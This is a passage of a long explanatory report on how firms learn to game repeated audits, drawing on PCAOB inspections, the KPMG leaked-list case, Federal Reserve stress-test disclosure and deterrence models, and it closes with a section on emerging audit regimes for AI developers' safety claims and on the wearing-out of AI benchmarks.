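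For an auditor with a clean record, hard work lowers the chance of a reported deficiency by 0.23 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.092. This reduction is worth 2 × 0.092 = 0.184 in the current inspection, and about another 0.047 because it makes a clean record more likely next time. The value of keeping a clean record therefore adds about a quarter to the benefit of hard work.

The total benefit of 0.231 is still less than the cost of 0.5, but costs also vary randomly in the model, so some auditors work hard anyway. The extra incentive raises the chance that an auditor works hard from 42.2 to 43.3 percent.

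Liu and Matsuno compare this policy with one that monitors every auditor at an intensity of 0.27, whatever their record. The policy based on past records requires 3 percent less monitoring in total. It reduces reported deficiencies by about 4 percent, but actual deficiencies by only about 0.4 percent. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the change in monitoring, so a regulator who looked only at the reports would greatly overestimate the improvement.

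The values are illustrative. The paper is a research proposal, and as of February 2026 Liu and Matsuno had not estimated the model from inspection data. The incentive to keep a clean record is plausible, but this work does not yet show how large it is.

### The stolen inspection lists at KPMG

The Board normally keeps its choice of audits secret until shortly before an inspection. In 2015 KPMG hired a Board employee who brought with him a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the Board planned to inspect. An employee still at the Board leaked further lists in 2016 and 2017. Senior people at KPMG used the lists to have staff go back over the paperwork for selected audits before the inspectors saw it. The scheme came to light in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over the lists and over cheating on internal training exams.

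KPMG had a strong motive to improve its results. In the round of inspections that POGO examined, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 50 percent of the KPMG audits they reviewed, compared with 20 to 27 percent at the other three firms.

Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 400 have weak evidence, and the Board will inspect 50. If the firm does not know which 50, it has to repair all 400 weak audits to be sure of a clean result. With a list of the 50, it needs to repair only about 20. The finding rate then falls from 40 percent to zero, although about 380 of the firm's audits are still weak.

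The leaked list told KPMG's staff whether each audit would be inspected, when otherwise they would have known only that it had a 5 percent chance. Fish sellers in Chile gained a similar advantage from a fixed timetable, but they learned it by watching the inspectors, without using confidential information. KPMG's staff had been through many inspections and still needed a leak to find out which audits the Board would choose, which suggests that the Board's selection was hard to predict from experience.

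The case shows that senior professionals were willing to risk their careers for the lists, but not how many findings the lists prevented. It also supports the idea that violations are harder to keep secret in a large organisation, although the leaks continued for about two years.

### The sudden improvement in 2025

The Board published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms in August 2026. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) shows that the Big Four's results were far better than in earlier years. The last column gives the rate of significant findings in Canada, from the country's audit regulator (CPAB, 2026).

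| Year of inspection | Big Four in the US | EY in the US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | | |
| 2023 | 26% | 37% | 34% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% | 23% |

The odds that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 are 1 in 14,000, according to the blog's calculation. This figure is based on treating the inspected audits as random draws, but the Board picks many of them by risk, so a change in how it chose audits could still account for some of the improvement.

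The firms may have improved. *EY reports improved audit quality* (Cohn, 2026) cites EY's own report, which describes the firm's biggest improvement ever in inspection findings. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Board staff found continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. But both accounts rely on the Board's inspections, so they cannot show whether the inspectors had become more lenient.

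There are reasons to suspect that they had. The SEC replaced all but one of the Board's members after the change of administration in 2025 and cut the Board's budget and staff. The year before, the Board had dated all four reports the same day, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the Board to remove findings its staff had proposed, but says this is speculation because the process is confidential.

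The Canadian figures are a rough cross-check on the American ones. Findings fell in both countries in 2024, which makes some real improvement plausible. In 2025 the American rate fell by more than half, while findings in Canada barely changed, even though many smaller firms there improved. The Canadian figures cover different firms and only 120 audits in 2025, so they cannot show whether the American improvement was real. A better test would be whether the companies whose auditors did so well in 2025 later have to correct their accounts less often.

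### The Board in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed the provision. Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026, and under him the Board has asked for views on changing its inspections. One option is to concentrate more on firms' quality controls, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

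In June the Board also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those controls, as Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If it made both changes, the Board would rely more on firms' internal systems while removing one outside check on them.

Penalties have also fallen. The Board and the SEC brought 39 enforcement actions involving auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, and total fines fell by 66 percent to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The Board brought 84 percent of its 2025 actions before its chair resigned in July. People and firms outside the United States received 93 percent of the fines.

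An audit firm can still lose business after a bad inspection. The Board interviewed more than 250 heads of audit committees, the groups of company directors who oversee the auditor. The committee heads said they look at trends in deficiencies and compare firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. This pressure depends on strict inspections, because directors cannot use the reports to tell careful auditors from careless ones if every firm receives a good report.

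### Who pays, who assigns and who measures again

The Gujarat reform changed the auditor's relationship with the client and added a check on the auditor's work, while the United States added only the check.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reform | US company audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
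| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges | The PCAOB |
| What the check covers | The written report | The pollution itself | Working papers and interviews |
| Main cost of a bad result | Loss of certification, in principle | Lower pay in the second year | A critical public report and possible loss of clients |

An inspector who reads an auditor's working papers can find out that the auditor skipped a test, but may not notice an invented result that is well documented. Repeating the measurement can reveal the invention without relying on the auditor's files, so better paperwork would not have helped an auditor in Gujarat whose readings were wrong.

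The Board could try something similar by having a separate team contact a company's banks and customers again for a random sample of audits. Bank records would still show the balance on the date of the accounts. Other evidence, such as the goods in a warehouse at year-end, disappears, so the second team would have to count those goods at almost the same time as the auditor.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in the United States. A new auditor can measure the wastewater at a textile plant in a day, but may need months to understand a multinational company. Only a few audit firms are large enough for such clients, and the Big Four audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market by value. Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier to introduce because companies could keep their auditors. But as long as companies could replace them, auditors would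 still risk losing future work by giving an unwelcome opinion.

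## Bank stress tests and the choice of when to inspect and what to disclose

The accounting board keeps secret which audits it will inspect until shortly before an inspection, and KPMG's staff went to great lengths to find out. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, similarly kept secret the models behind its yearly stress test of large banks until October 2025, when it published them despite the objection that banks would exploit them. Economists have studied when a regulator should disclose what it checks and when, and several of their models also describe how firms learn from not being audited.

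### How the test sets a bank's capital

American officials first used stress tests in 2009 to restore confidence in the banks (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). The Federal Reserve now tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Each year it writes a scenario for a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, which it applied to 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock.

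The Federal Reserve then feeds data on each bank's loans and other positions into its own models, which project losses, revenue and capital over two years. Capital here is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and it is measured as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk. The further this ratio falls in the projection, the more capital the bank must hold in normal times.

A bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital has a capital ratio of 12 percent. If the models project $80 billion of losses and $50 billion of revenue, its capital would drop to $90 billion, or 9 percent. Leaving aside an addition for planned dividends, the three-point fall becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer". Adding the basic minimum of 4.5 percent gives a required ratio of 7.5 percent, or $75 billion of capital, and the very largest banks need more. A bank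 that falls below its required ratio faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

If this bank can rearrange its business so that the models miss $4 billion of losses, its requirement falls by $4 billion even though it is no safer. The bank has then adapted to the test without breaking any rule. The buffer can't go below 2.5 percent, so a bank already at that floor gains nothing from a lower projected loss. Researchers also have no independent measure of outcomes, because only a real recession of similar severity would show how much the bank would lose.

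### Predictable results and a known date

In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2016) found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. They argued that results had become more predictable and therefore arguably less informative.

Results could be predictable even if banks had not learned to beat the test. A bank with many credit card loans one year usually has many the next, so an accurate test should project similar losses. A bank may also know roughly what its loss will be without knowing how to lower it.

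Banks and their supporters have made the opposite complaint. ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, on the programme's "unreasonable year-over-year volatility". Both complaints can be true, because the buffer depends on losses minus revenue. Suppose the losses of the bank above rise by 5 percent, from $80 billion to $84 billion, and its revenue falls from $50 billion to $46 billion. Its buffer then rises by more than a quarter, from 3 to 3.8 percent.

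Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020) found more direct signs of adaptation in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests*. Tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when a test began, and the increase later reversed. The tested banks were much larger than the others, so the two groups' ratios may have followed different seasonal patterns. The extra capital was also real while it lasted. But the reversal resembles the dirtier air near American pollution monitors on days when they were not running, and it suggests that the ratio on the test date can make a bank look stronger than it usually is.

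Both studies cover tests from before 2020, when the Federal Reserve began using the results to set each bank's capital buffer. Banks now benefit more directly from a small improvement in their results, so the older evidence may understate their motive to improve them.

The test has started from banks' positions on 31 December. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed moving this date to 30 September, but banking associations opposed the change because they expected it to add volatility and work, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal* (2026). A bank can prepare for either date because it knows the date in advance. Using the average position over several months, or picking the date after it has passed, would make it much less useful for a bank to improve its position briefly.

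### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

Several business groups sued the Federal Reserve, claiming that keeping its stress test models secret broke the law on how federal agencies make rules. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that the Fed committed in 2024 to disclosing the models. On 24 October 2025 the Board of Governors voted 6–1 to propose regular disclosure. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that the Fed released the equations, variables and coefficients of every model with the proposal.

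The Board adopted the final rules by the same margin on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. They are largely similar to the proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, lists the main changes:

- The Federal Reserve will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models.
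- It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and use whichever produces the larger loss.
- From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results.

The first argument for disclosure is fairness, because a bank cannot effectively challenge a requirement if it can't see the calculation. Bowman complained that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. Outsiders may also find errors in the models that the staff have missed. The associations wanted the public to be able to comment on all model changes, not only material ones.

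Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, cast the only vote against the proposal and opposed the final rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and will buy temporary hedges they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks choose the same assets, the financial system becomes more exposed to them. Banks may also neglect their own risk models in favor of the official ones. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports that in an earlier speech he compared full disclosure to handing out the test in advance.

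Barr also expects the comment process to lower requirements. A bank will object where a model overstates its losses and keep quiet where the model understates them. An academic could report understated losses, but has less money at stake and probably less time. Annual review could also slow the staff when they need to adapt a model to a new product.

The two sides disagree about how much the changes would affect capital. Barr calculates that the proposed changes to three loss models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion across the banks. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have reason to inflate. The Federal Reserve says the final rules should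 not materially change total requirements.

The Federal Reserve also expects the rules to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half. If results varied independently from year to year around a stable level, averaging two years' results would cut the typical swing by exactly half. But averaging does not reduce the total reward for gaming a single test. A bank that takes one point off one year's result would lower its requirement by half a point for two years instead of one point for one year.

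Using the worse of two market shocks makes some gaming harder. For example, a trading business might lose $10 billion in the first shock and $2 billion in the second. A hedge that gains $8 billion in the first and loses $6 billion in the second would change those losses to $2 billion and $8 billion. The hedge would cut the measured loss by $8 billion if the test used only the first shock, but by only $2 billion if it used the worse of the two. A bank that knows both shocks in advance could still look for a better hedge.

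There is little evidence yet on who is right about gaming. The 2026 test mostly used the 2025 models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), so banks had seen much of the test beforehand. But the Board had decided to keep existing buffers until 2027, over the objection of Barr (2026) in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. A bank therefore could not lower its requirement in 2026 by gaming the test. There will be better evidence if banks move into asset types that the published models treat more leniently than the banks' own models do.

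### Why secrecy can also distort lending

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) is a theoretical analysis of whether regulators should reveal their stress-test models to banks. It finds that disclosure lets banks game the test, but secrecy makes them avoid some socially useful investments for fear of failing it.

An invented example shows both effects. A bank can make either or both of two loans, each earning it 10. The first carries a true risk worth 9, so society gains 1 if the bank makes it. The second carries a true risk worth 12, so society loses 2. The supervisor uses an imprecise model to charge the bank either 4 or 14 for the first loan and either 4 or 20 for the second, with equal probability. If the high charge on a loan is unexpected, the bank pays another 3 to raise capital quickly.

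When the model is secret, the bank expects the first loan to cost 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 and the second to cost 12 + 1.5 = 13.5. It makes neither, so society loses a useful loan. When the model is public, the bank makes each loan whenever its charge is 4. The first loan then brings an average benefit of 0.5 and the second an average loss of 1, so secrecy is better. If the first loan also benefited its borrower by 2, its average benefit would rise to 1.5 and disclosure would be better.

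A supervisor could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier, which would encourage the useful loan. Leitner and Williams find that this can solve the problem of too little investment, but that some disclosure may still be best, for instance when a shortage of capital would do little harm. Their argument depends on banks being unable to work out the model for themselves. After many years of published results, banks may already know part of it, so disclosure could do less harm than a comparison with complete secrecy implies. But knowing last year's loss is still less useful to a bank than knowing the coefficient on an asset it has never held.

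### Announcing what the auditor will check

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) considers when police should tell drivers which roads they are watching, and applies the answer to school exams. Secrecy works when police are plentiful or fines are high compared with the benefit of speeding. When the threat is too weak to deter speeding on every road, announcing which roads are watched at least stops speeding there.

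The same holds for a firm that can break ten rules and gain 100 from each violation, when the auditor has time to check three rules and always detects a violation of a rule it checks. If the penalty is 250 per violation and the auditor chooses the rules secretly at random, the expected penalty for each violation is 0.3 × 250 = 75. This is less than the gain of 100, so the firm breaks all ten. If the auditor announces the three, the firm obeys those and breaks the other seven. With a penalty of 400, the expected penalty under secrecy rises to 120 and the firm obeys all ten, but it would still obey only three if the auditor announced them.

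This is also why, in the hake model, it is better to concentrate inspectors on one market when there are too few to make every market risky. The reasoning assumes that the rules matter equally and that the firm knows how many the auditor will check but can't find out which ones.

Repeated audits can reveal which rules an auditor checks. If the auditor secretly chooses three of ten rules and checks the same three every year, the firm can learn them from the first audit and break the other seven. The auditor therefore has to change the selection between audits. Supervisors can easily redraw a sample of loan files every year, but changing the loss model is harder because a new one takes much longer to build and banks need some stability to plan their lending.

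### Random visits or fixed dates

The choice of timing involves a similar trade-off. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a firm whose effort affects its future quality and an inspector who can pay to learn that quality. Inspections encourage effort because they affect the firm's reputation, and they give the inspector useful information. Inspections should be random when the main concern is encouraging effort, but fixed dates can be better when information matters more and the firm needs little encouragement.

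A simplified calculation shows how random timing improves incentives. Suppose cutting corners creates a fault that disappears by itself at a rate of one per year, so that 37 percent of such faults remain after a year. If inspections come at completely random times, averaging one a year, the next inspection is as likely to come before the fault disappears as after. The firm therefore always faces a 50 percent chance that the inspector will find a new fault.

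If inspections fall on the same day every year, this chance is almost 100 percent the day before a visit but 37 percent the day after. To keep it at 50 percent or more at all times, the inspector would have to visit about every 8.3 months, or 44 percent more often.

Fixed inspection dates keep the regulator's information fresher than random ones. With one visit exactly every 12 months, the inspector's latest information is on average six months old. With random visits at the same average rate, it is on average 12 months old, and about one gap in seven lasts over two years. If the regulator needs current information and the firm needs little extra incentive to behave well, there is less reason to randomize. It can also be optimal to combine the two, by waiting a fixed time after each visit and then inspecting at random.

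These results depend on an inspector who can commit to a schedule and learns the firm's true quality on each visit. In the model, the firm never learns to hide a fault. Stress tests fit the information side of the model fairly well, because supervisors need comparable results for all banks at once. Random dates would matter more for checking whether a bank's balance sheet on the test date resembles its balance sheet for the rest of the quarter.

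### Deterrence after a conviction

Regulators often can't commit to an inspection schedule, and firms then have to infer how active the regulator is from its past actions. Deterrence that outlasts a crackdown and then fades is called residual deterrence. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, mention bread makers who cut their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions and companies that reported less aggressively after the SEC acted against others in their industry.

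They attribute the pattern to the cost of starting to inspect. A regulator that takes on a new industry has to hire specialists, buy equipment and study how the industry works. Once it has paid this cost, continuing to inspect is cheaper than stopping and restarting.

In their model, the regulator meets a new firm each period and decides whether to inspect while the firm decides whether to offend. Suppose inspecting costs 1 per period, starting after a pause costs another 3, and each conviction earns the regulator a reward of 10. In a single-period version, where firms know what the regulator did last, they offend 40 percent of the time if it was idle and 10 percent if it was already inspecting. At these rates, the expected reward from inspecting equals its cost, since 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.1 × 10 = 1.

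In the full model, firms see only past convictions. A conviction shows that the regulator has recently been inspecting and has paid the start-up cost, so firms think another inspection is likely and offend less. This is the opposite of the bomb-crater effect, in which people feel safer after an audit. The regulator keeps inspecting for a while, partly to avoid paying the start-up cost again and partly because some firms still offend. As time passes without a conviction, firms think it more likely that the regulator has stopped, and offending returns to its old level.

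If the start-up cost falls to zero, the episodes of residual deterrence disappear. But in the single-period example, firms would then offend 10 percent of the time whatever the regulator had done before, instead of 40 percent after an idle period. A permanent team of specialists may therefore deter more than a series of crackdowns, even though each crackdown has a visible after-effect.

The model also assumes that every inspected offender is convicted and that no firm lasts long enough to learn an inspector's habits. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a conviction deters other firms than for explaining a relationship between one regulator and one firm. Dilmé and Garrett also consider a regulator that cares about preventing offences rather than winning convictions. The same cycles can occur, but it is also possible that the regulator never inspects, because a conviction would deter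 nobody.

### What missed audits reveal

A firm can also learn from an audit that does not happen. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026), the firm doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or constrained. A constrained inspector can't audit often, for instance because of administrative obstacles. A functioning one audits more often but still misses some periods, so the firm can't be sure after one missed audit that its inspector is constrained.

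Suppose a constrained inspector audits with probability 0.1 in each period and a functioning one with probability 0.5. The firm first gives a probability of 0.2 to the inspector being constrained, so it expects an audit with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42. If no audit comes, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the inspector is constrained to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31.

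Each further missed audit moves the estimate in the same direction:

| Missed audits in a row | Probability that the inspector is constrained | Expected audit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

The firm from the first section gains 100 from a false report, faces a penalty of 1,200 and expects an audit to detect the lie half the time. It reports honestly as long as it thinks the chance of an audit is at least one in six. If it considers only the current period, it stays honest through five missed audits and lies after the sixth.

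A firm that concludes after six missed audits in a row that its inspector is constrained is usually right. Such a run happens to 53 percent of firms with a constrained inspector but to fewer than 2 percent of firms with a functioning one. Deterrence therefore fades mainly because firms had overestimated a constrained inspector. A functioning inspector can still fail to deter the few firms that have misjudged it, even with maximum effort.

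Lukyanov calls this situation a capacity trap. In the full model, a functioning inspector can choose between low and high effort. The table simplifies this by fixing the audit probability at 0.5. Under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads every firm willing to cheat to do so, and every functioning inspector to choose high effort.

An audit that finds nothing can reverse much of the learning. If one follows three missed audits, the probability that the inspector is constrained drops from 0.59 to 0.23, and the expected audit probability returns to 0.41. A clean audit also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which may give the inspector less reason to try hard next time.

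The model depends on several strong assumptions. A functioning inspector must audit more often than a constrained one even when making little effort, since otherwise a missed audit would not always suggest that the inspector is constrained. Inspectors never switch type, and firms see whether each audit took place. A detected violation ends the relationship between inspector and firm, whereas in practice most firms stay in business after a fine. The chance that an audit detects a violation is fixed, so firms never learn to hide violations.

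The theorem also gives little indication of how soon deterrence fails. In one of Lukyanov's examples, where players value a payoff in the next period at 90 percent of one today, 575 missed audits in a row guarantee the trap. The trap could begin much sooner, but the proof can't show when.

Raising the worst inspector's capacity helps more than raising the best one's. If a constrained inspector instead audits with probability 0.3 and a functioning one with probability 0.45, the firm again starts by expecting an audit with probability 0.42. After three missed audits, it expects one with probability 0.40, compared with 0.26 in the earlier example, because it learns less about the inspector from each missed audit.

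### Too many audits or too few

The Chilean inspections suggested that auditing often could weaken deterrence, since each visit could teach sellers how to get past the next. In the deterrence condition, learning loopholes lowers the detection probability. A long period without audits also weakens deterrence, because it lowers the audit probability that the firm expects.

After three missed audits in the example, another audit raises the expected audit probability from 0.26 to 0.41. This strengthens deterrence unless the audit also teaches the firm enough to cut the detection probability by more than about 36 percent, from 0.5 to below 0.32. The firm could stop fearing an audit after a few periods without one, but keep using a loophole for as long as the auditor uses the same method.

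The Chilean trial's comparison of frequent and infrequent visits was too imprecise to show where the balance lies. A month may also have been too short for sellers to conclude that the inspectors were weak, especially when they heard about visits elsewhere.

Firms learn much from a missed audit only if they expect frequent audits. If constrained and functioning inspectors audited with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, three missed audits would lower the expected audit probability only from 0.042 to 0.041. Most British taxpayers are very unlikely to face a random audit, so they can learn almost nothing from another year without one.

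Large banks know that they will face a stress test every year, so they can't infer anything from a gap between tests, but they can learn about the models and the starting date. Testing them less often would give them fewer results to study, but it would also leave supervisors with older information. Changing part of the test each year would make old lessons less useful while still giving supervisors annual results. However, supervisors must now seek comment on scenarios and material model changes, which gives banks time to study the changes before the test.

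## Repeated audits of AI developers' safety claims

Large American banks have been through many rounds of stress tests, but AI developers have not yet faced a mandatory yearly audit of their safety claims. A safety claim is a claim that an auditor can test about an AI system's risks or the safeguards around it. A developer might claim that its model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, or that the company monitors every AI agent its staff use.

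Illinois has passed the first state law in the US that requires yearly audits of AI developers' safety claims, starting in 2028. Nobody can measure whether the audits deter false claims, or for how long, until several rounds have taken place. Until then, any answer has to be based on the audit rules, what happens to AI tests that developers use repeatedly, and the experience of industries with a longer record of audits.

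### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to report on safety, but Illinois is the first state to require them to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley draws the same contrast with parts of the European Union's AI Act, which also rely on self-reporting by developers (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

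Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human oversees. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how well it follows its plan. The auditor checks compliance with all of these duties, so the audit can test whether the company's claims are true as well as whether the required documents exist.

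The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may restrict copying and note-taking or insist that auditors read it on site.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These offices can ask for further access, but the developer may still redact what it shows them, so the state might not see everything the auditor wrote.

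A false statement, a missing audit or a failure to follow the plan carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. If the audit probability for any one claim is 0.2 and the detection probability is 0.7, the largest expected penalty for a first false claim is 0.2 × 0.7 × $1 million = $140,000. A developer at the $500 million threshold takes in that much in about two and a half hours. If a false claim lets it release a profitable model a week earlier, the fine alone will probably not deter it.

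Other consequences may matter more than the fine. Customers and insurers can read the published summary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are investigating AI companies more aggressively, so a bad audit could contribute to a lawsuit far more expensive than the fine. But the Illinois act excuses any statement that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which protects honest mistakes but also makes false claims harder to punish.

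### Optional audits and voluntary promises

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the company being assessed to pay the auditor market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. McNerney, describes the law as the nation's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

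Developers do have one reason to use it, which is that an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore want an audit that finds no problems, but it has less reason to want a thorough one unless the state withdraws recognition from lenient auditors, which the law allows.

The other law, AB 1405, concerns auditors' independence. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law must register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars this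 only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer later therefore still has a reason to please it. The auditor's report goes to the client and must list any gaps in the evidence.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) for the European Commission, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to bring in independent external evaluators as well as run their own tests. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. They report to the Commission's AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries.

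The AI Act also sets fines for developers that give the Commission misleading information when it asks for documents. These fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, carries no penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The auditor is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the passages in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*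 (The Western Journal, 2026). The four commitments do not specify how often the auditor should do this or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

The accord also sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will know them well before any auditor applies them, much as banks can now study changes to the stress test in advance. Crowell & Moring adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

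Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something closer to permanent oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). How much these evaluators deter will depend on who can dismiss them and what they may publish without permission.

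| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | How often | What becomes public | Cost of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the developer | No fixed interval | No duty to publish the report | No fine for the developer under these acts |
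| EU code of practice | The developer | When it assesses a model, with exceptions | A summary, where necessary | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | No duty to publish | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Continuously | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty under the pledge |

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can differ greatly in depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the most capable systems:

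- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all such systems. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly draw conclusions about one particular system.
- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the whole company.
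- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The levels mainly describe the detection probability, meaning how likely an audit is to expose a false claim it checks, and give less information about how many claims the auditor checks. If a shallow audit checks every claim each year and detects 30 percent of the false ones, a false claim has a 30 percent chance of discovery. If a deeper audit detects 70 percent of the false claims it checks but covers only a fifth of all claims, the chance is 14 percent. The deeper audit may still have a better effect on later honesty, since tax audits that missed hidden income made participants in the Vienna experiment less honest.

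These detection rates are invented, and the levels rank audits by access and rigour, not by how many false claims auditors have caught. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though this does not make the distinctions between levels less useful. The Illinois act does not set a level, but its right of access to all reasonably necessary material could support an AAL-2 audit if the auditor asks for enough.

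### How AI tests wear out

The closest direct evidence on repetition comes from benchmarks, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare their models. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published a review concluding that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

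Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent, about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark flawed in September.

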